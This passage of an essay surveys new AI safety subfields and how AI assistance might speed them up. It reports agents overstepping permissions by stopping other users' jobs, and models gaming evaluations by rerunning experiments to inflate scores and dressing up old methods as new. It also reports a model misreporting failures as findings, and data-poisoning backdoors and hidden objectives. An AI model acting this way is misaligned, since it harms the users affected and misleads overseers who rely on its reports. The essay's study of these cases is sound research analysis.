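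Teams chose the budget far more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and no more than 5 for the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Stronger models therefore don't always make worse teams, and a developer can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

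Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders to emergencies. Each coder looked after its own module. Teams were less likely to run the complete system on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it when they did. Across models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the system, seen the harm and tried to fix it.

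That result is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers used a language model to label these behaviors from the transcripts and gave it the outcome of each run, which could have influenced the labels even though they instructed it to quote evidence for each one. On the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained the gap for only one model.

The evidence on remedies is better, because the researchers changed one thing at a time. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and letting it change any file worked better. Adding a written safety specification from the manager worked best. With both changes, the share of sepsis cases caught was 32 percentage points higher than with an ordinary team. The two changes also brought teams close to single agents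 on the news task, except with Opus 4.6. A similar combination was the most effective in a test where teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals.

### Multi-agent safety: agents with different users

People increasingly have their own AI agents use resources they share with others, such as a calendar or a computing budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this in 77 scenarios across four settings, comparing teams in which each agent served one user against a single coordinator that served everyone. The agents had no common goal, but their users' requests left room for compromise.

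The table shows how Claude Opus 5 agents scored when they could message one another. The computing budget and code release scores are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic score is the share of cases where an urgent patient got a timely appointment and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Team | Coordinator | What helped the team most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 30% | 64% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
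| Code release with a deadline | 81% | 92% | A common priority order and a rule to drop the last item |
| Fully booked clinic | 71% | 84% | Strict instructions for booking urgent patients |
| Group orders and trips | Met a user's special request about half as often as the coordinator | | A block on checkout until the agent had read its messages |

Some of these failures look quite ordinary in detail. In larger groups sharing a computing budget, most agents never did anything. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. In the group orders, an agent almost always received another user's request, but often placed the order before reading it. Other behavior was more worrying. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did, but in most of its group-order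 runs at least one agent made an unfounded claim about a person, according to a Claude judge that the researchers had not checked against human judgment.

Both experiments suggest that more communication is not a general solution. Group chats were unreliable in the experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, and in the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without a direct messaging channel than with one. Putting one agent in charge isn't a general solution either, since a lead helped with the computing budget, but giving a lead sole control of checkout barely improved group orders. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a much simpler remedy for a different failure, in which nine agents running on the same model tend to crowd one option because they make the same choice. In two of the four models tested, giving each agent a different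 number raised the average number of completed jobs from between 5 and 6 out of 8 to 7.25, while giving them all the same number didn't help.

The subfield therefore has part of a shared framework. Researchers agree on a good basic experiment, which is to compare a group of agents with a single agent doing the same job. Both of the larger studies cite Hammond and colleagues' report, but neither uses its list of risk factors to predict which remedies will work in which settings. The comparison will also be harder to make outside the laboratory, where agents from many companies meet and nobody can appoint a coordinator.

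Both studies came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, which is a good sign for the supply of researchers but makes the work dependent on one company. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). Paliskara and colleagues say most researchers can't afford this.

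Developers have a reason to want this research now. In the Hugging Face attack, many agents together did what their developer had meant to prevent, and companies are already selling tools that run teams of agents. In the older subfields, developers usually started using the research shortly after a need like this arose.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues called for ways to measure human influence over economies, cultures and governments. The closest attempt so far is a narrower study from January 2026, in which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the founding paper, analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort people's picture of reality, leave them with value judgments that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations,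 but were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects.

The ratings fit the theory well. A company that trains its models to please users might unintentionally weaken those users' judgment. But institutions still rely on the work, votes and taxes of people who take bad advice from chatbots, so the study does not test the founding paper's central claim about what happens when institutions no longer need people.

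Research from other fields addresses parts of that claim. In a 2024 economic model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages eventually collapse if machines can do every task, but the model doesn't show what happens to political influence afterward. Perhaps the nearest historical parallel is governments funded by oil instead of taxes, which political scientists have studied for decades. They have a century of data from many countries but still disagree about how much oil weakens democracy. Researchers are therefore unlikely to measure AI's effect on governments in a year or two.

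The subfield has a clear account of how the loss could happen, but researchers have not agreed on what sign would show that the process has started. Kulveit's group in Prague works on the problem, and some of the founding authors held a workshop in Vancouver in July 2025 on whether a world with very advanced AI has any good stable outcomes. No company or government is publicly known to have based a decision on the subfield's results.

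### AI-enabled coups

Davidson and colleagues were especially worried about secret loyalties, where someone trains an AI to serve one person while it appears to serve everybody. The most relevant experiments come from other subfields. In March 2025, a month before the coups paper, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data. Most outsiders today have the same limited access.

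In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase, and that the number hardly depended on the model's size. Planting unwanted behavior might therefore take little data, though producing gibberish is far simpler than being loyal to a would-be dictator. Together, the two experiments suggest that auditors need deep access to a model to rule out a hidden purpose, but neither measures how likely a coup is.

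The subfield may already have influenced a safeguard. Claude's constitution forbids the model to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. Anthropic reasons that such seizures have always needed many people's cooperation, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". *AI-Enabled Coups* makes a very similar argument. But the constitution cites no source for this reasoning, and the idea that tyrants depend on obedience is centuries old, so we can't show that Anthropic relied on the paper.

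The safeguard also has a gap, because the constitution is written for Anthropic's general-access models and the company has some specialized models that don't fully fit it. People plotting a coup from inside a developer or an army would probably use a specialized model, or train a new one without the rule. Stopping them would take audits and limits on who can give orders to the most capable systems, and someone other than the people being restrained would have to enforce both.

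Few people work on the subject full-time. Forethought, the small research nonprofit where Davidson and Hadshar work, has produced much of the research.

### What conference papers miss

The new subfields hardly appear at the main machine-learning conferences, even though AI safety as a whole has grown very fast there. Researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 by title and abstract. The model sorted the papers into four classes, such as AI safety and general capabilities, and then assigned the safety papers to 17 subdomains. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% (9 papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS.

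Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 were about interpretability, 457 about alignment training, 45 about multi-agent safety and 2 about AI welfare. Safety cases, gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups had no categories of their own, so any papers on them would be counted under headings such as policy and governance, which had 26 papers.

This probably has more to do with what was counted than with the new subfields' youth, since 91% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later. The count covers only papers accepted for the main conferences, so it leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and forum posts. It would miss the experiment that *Aligning AI Teams* builds on, which appeared at an ICLR workshop. Much of the other work belongs to philosophy, law or economics, whose authors have little reason to submit to a machine-learning conference. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026)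 cites, for example, a Cambridge University Press book on AI welfare, a working paper from Eleos and New York University, and a report from the Center for AI Safety.

Small categories are also sensitive to classification mistakes. A paper on how models represent pleasure and pain could reasonably count as interpretability or welfare, and moving two papers into welfare would double its total.

The paper count is an even poorer guide to whether anybody uses the research. Dangerous-capability evaluations, which every leading developer now runs, had only 55 papers, about a twelfth as many as interpretability, and control had 9. Still, researchers who stay out of conferences miss the chance to find reviewers and doctoral students there, and frequent forum posts can make a small group look larger than it is.

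### The five subfields compared

The table gives the position in December 2026, when the oldest of the five subfields is less than three years old.

| Subfield | Shared framework | Renewing supply of people | Use by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cases | Mostly; reviewers can dispute single claims, but there is no agreed test of a model's character | Partly, by borrowing evaluators and control researchers | Yes; Anthropic's reports of October 2025 and August 2026, though the company judges its own case |
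| AI welfare | No; researchers disagree about what counts as evidence | Starting; several fellowships by early 2026 | Partly; Anthropic's policies from 2025 and its November 2026 ban rest on an argument, not on measurements |
| Multi-agent safety | Partly; a common type of experiment, but little ability to predict which remedy will work | Starting; recent work depends heavily on one company's fellowship | None known |
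| Gradual disempowerment | Partly; a clear mechanism without an agreed way to measure it | Not yet; a few small groups | None known |
| AI-enabled coups | Partly; clear threats, with tests borrowed from other subfields | Not yet; a few researchers | Possibly; a rule in Claude's January 2026 constitution that names no source |

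## Can more people or AI assistance speed up a new subfield?

A new subfield can try to mature faster by recruiting more people or by giving more of its work to AI. Both would help, but it most lacks people who can tell good work in the subfield from bad, and neither recruiting newcomers nor using current AI models adds many such people quickly.

### How fast the workforce is growing

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimates that the AI safety field grew from 400 full-time equivalent workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Over the same period, the number doing technical research doubled to about 600, and the number working on policy, governance and advocacy rose from 100 to 500.

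Those totals imply growth of about 40% a year. McAleese fitted curves to data going back to 2010 and got lower rates, 21% for technical work and about 30% for non-technical work. Part of the difference comes from better counting, because the 2025 count includes more organizations than the 2022 one. The 30% rate is also hard to project forward, because a straight line fitted the non-technical data well, and a field that adds the same number of people every year grows by a smaller percentage each time.

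Readers of the analysis found other problems. It lists only 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and one reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40. McAleese counted teams that work on safety full-time, which leaves out staff who do some safety research alongside other work. He also assumed that every organization had always been its present size, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the counts for early years and makes growth look slower than it was. Another reader noticed that revisions kept raising the figures for past years, and inferred that the true number might be 1.5 to 2 times the current count. For technical work, that would mean 900 to 1,200 people instead of 600.

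The new subfields would be tiny even if the count were doubled. The list has 11 FTEs under multi-agent alignment, 8 of them in Vincent Conitzer's research group. Forethought, which produces much of the work on coups, has 8 FTEs across all its subjects, and the AI welfare group Eleos isn't listed. Twenty people is therefore a generous starting size for some of these subfields.

A subfield with an annual growth rate of g takes ln(5) / ln(1 + g) years to grow from 20 people to 100. The table starts in December 2026.

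| Annual growth | Years to reach 100 | Date | People at end of 2027 | People at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 8.4 | Spring 2035 | 24 | 43 |
| 30% | 6.1 | Early 2033 | 26 | 57 |
| 100% | 2.3 | Spring 2029 | 40 | 320 |

A subfield would gain only four to six people by the end of 2027 if it grew at the rates McAleese measured for the whole field. But a single subfield can grow much faster than the average. McAleese's list dates all three evaluations organizations, which have 100 staff in total, to 2023. The largest, Britain's AI Security Institute, had government money and hired senior people from AI companies.

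It is much harder to keep doubling the number of people in a subfield every year. Each member would have to train one newcomer a year, including members who joined the year before, most of whom are still learning the subfield themselves.

### Training newcomers or redirecting experts

MATS, the largest program for new AI safety researchers, lasts about three months, and many fellows stay for another six to twelve. The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts about four months. Fellows can produce useful results in that time, as the two multi-agent studies from autumn 2026 show, but they usually work on a question that a mentor helped choose. Learning to choose questions on their own takes longer. A fellow who starts in early 2027 and needs another year or two of supervised work might be independent in 2028 or 2029.

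A doctorate takes three or four years in Britain and usually five or more in the United States. A student who starts in autumn 2027 would finish between 2030 and about 2033, although most doctoral students publish research well before they graduate. If a subfield is forecast to have only until 2027 to make a difference, doctoral funding is useful mainly in case the forecast is wrong.

The number of supervisors limits how many newcomers a subfield can train. Suppose that 5 of its 20 members can supervise, that each takes two fellows a year, and that half the fellows stay. The subfield then gains five people a year, or 25%, which is close to the growth McAleese measured. More money for stipends would not raise this rate. If five experienced researchers joined and could supervise equally well, the subfield would gain 15 people in a year (the five researchers and ten former fellows) and grow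 by 75%. But the researchers would first need some months to learn the subject.

Experienced researchers already know how to run a project and when to abandon one. Conitzer was an established game theorist before starting the group that now makes up most of the multi-agent category, and Tom Davidson had spent years on takeoff speeds before writing about coups. Companies may also trust experienced researchers more. Beth Barnes, whose team tested GPT-4 before its release, had worked at OpenAI, as had Paul Christiano, who founded the center that housed the team. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, but a company is probably more willing to show an unreleased model to people it knows.

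Redirecting experts also has drawbacks. An interpretability researcher who moves to AI welfare leaves a gap in interpretability, so AI safety as a whole gains less than the new subfield does. Recruiting from philosophy, political science or safety engineering avoids that loss. Experts can also bring the blind spots of their old field, as the molecular biologists did when they wrote rules about epidemics without consulting enough people who studied infection. A subfield that recruits from a divided discipline will probably inherit its disputes. For example, consciousness researchers had rival theories long before anyone applied them to language models.

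### How much research AI already does

AI models can start work without a training program. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate draws on Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a list of more than sixty research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. Anthropic relied on its own models for the ratings, so the rapid rise is more informative than the exact level.

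AI's share of the work doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, Anthropic would finish its research in 74% of the original time, or about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* described its research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's later estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration also mainly reflects AI assisting researchers rather than working alone, as Globaia notes.

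OpenAI's researchers use AI in much the same way. By mid-August, AI agents at the company were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents wrote code, monitored experiments and fixed broken tools so well that one team stopped holding office hours to help colleagues. But high-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed a person to step in at least once.

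This help is expensive for anyone outside the companies. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. Twenty researchers using the same amount, 230 days a year, would spend about $2.8 million. That is more than the $2 million a year that Snodin and Kinniment took as a sign of risk-tolerant funding for a whole field.

Tests by Epoch AI, an independent research group, give a less favorable picture of AI's ability to do research. Its staff gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the results as they would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the output length of the models it was testing so tightly that 22% of the runs returned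 no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

When the group repeated the test in November with newer models, none of the six met the employee standard on any task (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a second model would be a poor substitute for a human reviewer. Two Claude models did reach the level of a hired contractor at analyzing a data center.

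Anthropic's and Epoch's results are compatible because Anthropic measured how much work AI leads while people supervise it, and Epoch measured whether the AI's work was usable without fixes. A subfield with good supervisors could benefit a lot from models that fail Epoch's test. The failures may not last long, since Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November, 17 points above the best score a month earlier.

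### Why easily checked work speeds up first

AI makes the fastest progress where it can check its own results. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, gives two reasons. A developer can train a model on such tasks by rewarding the attempts that pass. The model can also check its work as it goes, by repeatedly writing tests, running them and fixing whatever fails. A bad decision rarely ruins the project, because a later test exposes it.

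Redwood Research estimated in early 2026 that AI's time horizon was about 20 times as long on big software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas as it was on METR's tasks. Being able to check results during the work seemed to matter more than whether the developer could check them during training.

The same post describes attempts to automate small safety projects. AI could complete fairly simple pieces of work that would take an unaided person a day to a few weeks. The main obstacle was the models' poor judgment. They made somewhat bad choices or treated a result as good when it wasn't. More thorough work partly made up for this, but much of the extra work had little value.

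A clear score does not remove the need for judgment. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two models tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. The better one achieved 15% of the published method's gains, after an adjustment for how much its own method slowed training. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that chance would lift their scores, and their transcripts show that they knew this would be misleading. Their reports also made old methods sound new. People therefore had to check every result, which used up some of the time AI had saved.

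Owen and Bye could catch this because they had a baseline, a score and a human paper for comparison. AI welfare researchers have nothing equivalent. AI could run ten thousand tests of a model's preferences in a week, but a researcher who thinks preferences reveal nothing about experience would learn nothing from them. A subfield like this will probably gain least from AI until its researchers agree on what to measure.

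Multi-agent safety is better suited to AI assistance because some of its results can be measured. For example, AI could try hundreds of ways to organize a team of agents and keep those that raise the share of sepsis cases the team's software catches. Research on secret loyalties has a similar advantage, because researchers who plant a loyalty in a test model know what auditors should find. Gradual disempowerment has no widely accepted measure yet.

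Adopting a measure only because AI can work with it would be a mistake. AI would soon raise the score whether or not the score reflected anything important, and a small subfield might not have enough people to notice. In 2017, a robot hand scored well on a measure of this kind by only appearing to grasp a ball.

AI progress on tasks that are hard to check may not stay far behind progress on tasks that are easy to check. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks, and that the models are also improving on tasks that are difficult to score. Anthropic tested Claude's judgment at difficult points in real research sessions by comparing its choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude's choice held up 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude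 writes 80% of its own code*. There is good evidence that checkable work speeds up first, but much less evidence about how long other work will take to speed up.

### The steps AI can shorten

Coding, running experiments and reading earlier work are the easiest steps to speed up. AI already does some of this work in the new subfields. A language model sorted the conference papers for the count of safety research, and one researcher could collect thousands of responses for the study on measuring AI preferences. Few small groups could have carried out either project if people had needed to do every step.

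Agreement on the problem is harder to speed up, because researchers have to read one another's arguments, object to them and sometimes change their minds. AI could write twenty frameworks for assessing a model's welfare in an afternoon, but the extra options could make it harder for the subfield to choose one. AI might still help by identifying the assumption that divides two camps. In the dispute over whether computation is enough for consciousness, however, both sides already know what they disagree about.

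Some evidence also arrives at a fixed pace. To find out whether a government funded by taxes on AI profits pays less attention to its citizens, researchers need to observe budgets and elections, which they cannot speed up. A simulated society could suggest what to look for, but it could not settle the question, because critics would doubt that real institutions behave the same way. Multi-agent researchers have a milder version of this problem, since agents from many companies may interact differently outside the laboratory.

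Trust takes time because outsiders want to see whether earlier work holds up and have to decide how much access to give. Faster analysis would not have persuaded Anthropic to redact less of what METR found, for instance. AI-written research adds another difficulty because, if AI drafts the safety case for a new model, a regulator has to trust that AI as well as the company.

Engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate this kind of limit. If a process takes T years and AI makes a share p of it s times as fast, the new duration is T × (1 − p + p/s). Suppose a subfield needs eight years to produce usable results, and AI makes 60% of that process five times as fast. That part shrinks from 4.8 years to just under one, but the other 3.2 years don't change, so the whole process still takes about 4.2 years.

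The next table shows how the result changes with the share of the path that AI can speed up.

| Share that AI speeds up | Years left if that share is five times as fast | Years left if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 60% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 2.9 | 1.6 |

Raising the share of work that AI speeds up from 60% to 80% saves more time than making AI infinitely fast at the original 60%. Anthropic has run into this limit, according to The Next Web. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review of that code became the constraint, which Anthropic describes as an example of Amdahl's law.

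A subfield that started an eight-year path in December 2026 would finish at the end of 2034 without AI. With the 60% share and the fivefold speed-up, it would finish in early 2031, just too late for a window that closes at the end of 2030. No combination in the table would let it finish by the end of 2027.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, but some can overlap. For example, researchers can build a relationship with a company while they are still arguing about definitions. If they could do half of the slow work alongside the other half, the 3.2 years of slow work would take 1.6, and the whole path would take about 2.6 years. That would save as much time as making AI useful for most of the remaining slow work.

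### Gaining ground on capabilities research

AI also speeds up capabilities research, the work that makes models more powerful, so the window closes sooner. Suppose that without AI the window would close in four years and the subfield would need eight. The subfield would be half finished when the window closed. Now suppose AI makes capabilities research twice as fast, so that the window closes in two years, and shortens the subfield's path to 4.2 years, as in the earlier example. The subfield would then be 48% finished when the window closed, slightly less than without AI.

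A subfield therefore gains ground only if its own speed-up is larger than that of capabilities research. (The forecasts of when the window might close mostly allow for faster AI research already, so we should not shorten them a second time.)

Capabilities researchers have several advantages over safety researchers. Their progress is easier to measure, AI companies fund their work generously, and they can use the strongest models before outsiders can. Their numbers may also be growing faster. A reader of McAleese's analysis suggested that the capabilities workforce grows by 30 to 40% a year. If so, and if the technical safety workforce grows by 21% a year, the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers falls by 7 to 14% each year.

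Capabilities researchers lose much of the benefit of working faster because they have to wait for computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a guess that they would have to work about five times as fast for overall AI progress to double. The AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times, and a statement by Anthropic implies roughly 40 times. A philosopher writing about AI welfare needs almost no computing power, so they could in principle keep more of the benefit.

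How much a subfield can speed up depends on how much of its work consists of reaching agreement, making observations and building trust. Among the new subfields, safety cases and audits for secret loyalties have the best prospects, because AI can do many of the steps and companies already have reasons to want the results. Research on gradual disempowerment probably has the worst prospects, since it depends on slow changes in institutions and has no agreed measure. This ranking is a judgment, as nobody has measured how much AI speeds up any of the five subfields.

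Slowing capabilities research would also help a subfield catch up, but partial restrictions may not slow it much. After agents compromised OpenAI's research systems in July 2026, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it further restricted experiments with its Astra models because of their possible hacking abilities. The number of processors assigned to those experiments fell by another 59% in a week, but more work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that its researchers will naturally find other uses for computing power freed by new controls. A limit on one model therefore delays research much less than a limit on all of a company's experiments.

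### Does human expertise add to AI's work or multiply it?

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 post, compares two simple answers to the question of whether a few more human researchers matter if AI will soon do most research.

In the additive model, solving a problem takes a certain amount of research, whether people or AI do it. If people contribute 10 units and AI contributes 990, doubling the human contribution raises the total by 1%. Research done today then hardly matters, except where it speeds up results that somebody needs before AI can take over the research.

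In the multiplicative model, people direct AI and judge what it produces, so useful output is H × A, where A is the amount of AI work and H is how well people can use it. Doubling H doubles the output, however much AI work there is. What researchers learn today becomes more valuable as AI improves, because they can apply it to far more work.

H measures understanding, so adding people doesn't necessarily increase it. A hundred new fellows who can't tell a sound welfare experiment from a confused one would barely raise it. One reader of the post suggested that some people may even have negative competence, because they use AI to produce convincing mistakes. The misleading reports in Owen and Bye's experiment would have fooled anyone who lacked the skill to check them.

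Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides some evidence for the multiplicative model. It analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. But more work is not necessarily better work, and experts may have brought tasks that were easier to describe. People in every major occupation also succeeded at coding tasks, which suggests that expertise matters less when anyone can see whether a program runs.

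Another reader objected that human supervision of this sort won't be the bottleneck for long. In this reader's view, someone who wants AI to solve a particular problem should work on scalable oversight instead, because better oversight would let companies safely use stronger models, which would help in every subject. The reply was that nobody can scientifically estimate the chance that a given model causes a catastrophe, so we can't tell when oversight is good enough without more basic research.

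The objection is strongest for problems with clear answers. If a stronger model can prove that its solution works, the supervisor's knowledge of the subject hardly matters. The objection is weaker for the new subfields, because people could oversee a model's honesty perfectly and still not know what to count as evidence of welfare, or how much political influence they should refuse to give up. The objector partly agreed, and listed very conceptual problems and policy among the work that will be hard to accelerate with AI.

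The multiplicative model can also hold only until AI exceeds all human experts. After that, the earlier investment in H helps only through the frameworks and decisions people made beforehand. That point could be a year away or less under the shortest forecasts and more than a decade away under Erdil's.

Until then, small subfields can raise H by adding a few people. If five people can judge a subfield's results, five more would double that number. Doubling it in interpretability, which has hundreds of papers and well over a hundred researchers, would be a large undertaking.

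## When is early work worth more than later work?

Even a subfield that cannot mature before the window closes may produce something useful. Whether people should work on it now or later depends on how the value of a year's work changes with when it is done. Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) describes one effect that favors waiting and four that favor starting early.

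### Ord's five effects

Nearsightedness is the effect that favors waiting. When a risk is still far off, it is hard to see which work will matter. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another risk was more urgent, that mainstream researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that policy work would have done more good. If she had started ten years later, she could have avoided these mistakes and used better tools.

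Course-setting favors an early start because it changes the direction of later work, so it is worth more when there is more later work to redirect. Self-improvement is similar. A degree or a better-run organization pays off for longer if it comes sooner. Growth means using labor now to get more labor or money later. Ord guessed that an hour of building a movement early on could produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. (Field-building covers both self-improvement and growth among researchers.)

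The last effect is serial depth, the number of stages that must be done in order. Adding builders to a skyscraper does not let them put up the tenth floor before the ninth. Ord was least sure about this effect, because the examples he knew from business lasted a couple of years at most.

Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. Ord thought that research done that far ahead on a specific danger could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while course-setting or growth might have ten times as much. He therefore recommended putting more effort into course-setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade, and more into specific research after that. That decade ended in 2024, when the first of the five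 new subfields appeared.

He allowed some exceptions. Early research can show whether a risk is credible, win academic respect and keep a movement from becoming too abstract. But in those cases he valued early research for its effect on later work.

### The same effects in two to five years

The table applies simple arithmetic to Ord's effects. The first row assumes that his tenfold loss from nearsightedness builds up at a steady rate over 30 years, or about 7% a year. The second assumes that a whole group spends one year on course-setting or training. To break even over a window of T years, the group then has to be T / (T − 1) times as productive in the remaining T − 1 years.

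| | 30-year window | 5-year window | 2-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value that specific research keeps if done at the start instead of the end | 10% | 68% | 86% |
| Gain in productivity needed to justify a year of preparation | 3% | 25% | 100% |
| Size of a group that grows 25% a year, compared with today | about 800 times | 3.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Value of money that earns 3% a year, compared with today | 2.4 times | 1.16 times | 1.06 times |

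Nearsightedness matters much less in a short window. Assuming a steady rate is probably too optimistic, because AI now changes faster than it did in 2014. If one year now brings as much change as three did then, research done five years early keeps about a third of its value, which is still three times what Ord feared. Waiting also uses up a larger share of a short window. A group that waits one year out of two gives up half its working time to avoid losing 7 to 20% of its research's value.

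The effect varies across the new subfields. Multi-agent researchers can already study the kinds of agent teams that companies sell, but those studying gradual disempowerment still have to guess how a government would behave once it no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes.

Course-setting is still worthwhile if it is quick. A year of it is hard to justify in a two-year window, but a six-week review only has to make the remaining work 6% better to make up for the time it takes, and choosing a better problem can easily do that. Likewise, spending a few weeks learning a new tool may be worthwhile, but a long degree is not.

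If timelines are short, growing a subfield loses most of its value. At 25% a year, a group takes about 21 years to grow a hundredfold, and even a group that doubles every year needs more than six and a half. Recruiting people who can already do the work is an important exception and keeps much of its value. If 20 hours of conversation persuade an experienced researcher to join a subfield, that person may put in 1,800 hours within a year, or 90 hours of work for each hour of conversation. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the return is still nine hours of work for each hour of conversation.

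Serial depth, the amount of work that has to be done in sequence, matters much more when timelines are short. A delay of a couple of years is small in a 30-year window but uses up all of a two-year one. If a project's stages only just fit in the time available, it has to start now. If they don't fit, starting now helps only if an early stage is useful by itself or the window turns out to be longer than expected.

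### Planning for a window of unknown length

Forecasts for transformative AI run from 2027 to 2050, and Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, argues that planners should take that whole range seriously. If they knew that little time was left, they could put most of their effort into direct research. His example of slower work is writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. In March 2026 he thought there was a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the risk of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value.

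Ord also includes founding a research field in his list of slow but valuable projects. Ten years earlier, Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", and Ord did not know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

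Suppose p is the chance that transformative AI arrives before a slow project produces results. If the project would be worthless in that case, it is a better choice than the best quick project only if its results would be more than 1 / (1 − p) times as valuable when they arrive in time. That threshold is 1.25 times when p is 20%, twice at 50% and five times at 80%. Ord's advice therefore depends heavily on his own estimate of p.

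Ryan Greenblatt, replying to *Broad Timelines*, gave about a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, and thought most people should focus on short timelines. He argued that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if timelines are long, and that work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if they are short. This seems right for a safeguard on an existing model but less clearly right for a shared framework, because a subfield that settles its definitions in a hurry may have to work with bad ones for years.

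Ord thinks that governments do far too little to prepare for AI arriving early, but that people already working on the problem may be betting too heavily on it. One reader replied that almost no research reports on problems other than alignment discuss how to solve them on short timelines. That criticism applies to much of the work on gradual disempowerment and AI welfare. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests measuring how much of the community's effort goes toward each timeline, which would help settle this disagreement.

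### Cotton-Barratt's two models

After Ord published his 2014 essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out a reason for early research that the essay had left out. If AI comes soon, far fewer people will have had time to work on its dangers than if it comes late, so each person's work matters more. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), he turned this argument into two models that compare work aimed at early AI with work aimed at late AI. He called AI early if it reached roughly human level within 20 years, and late if it took 20 to 70.

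Both models assume that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. In that case, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps about as much as going from 100 to 200, so an extra researcher-year is worth less when more work has already been done.

In the first model, extra work now has no effect on how much others do later. The value of early-AI work divided by the value of late-AI work is then the product of three ratios:

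1. The probability of early AI divided by the probability of late AI.
2. The relevance of today's work to early AI divided by its relevance to late AI, which allows for nearsightedness.
3. The total work that people will ever do on late AI divided by the total for early AI.

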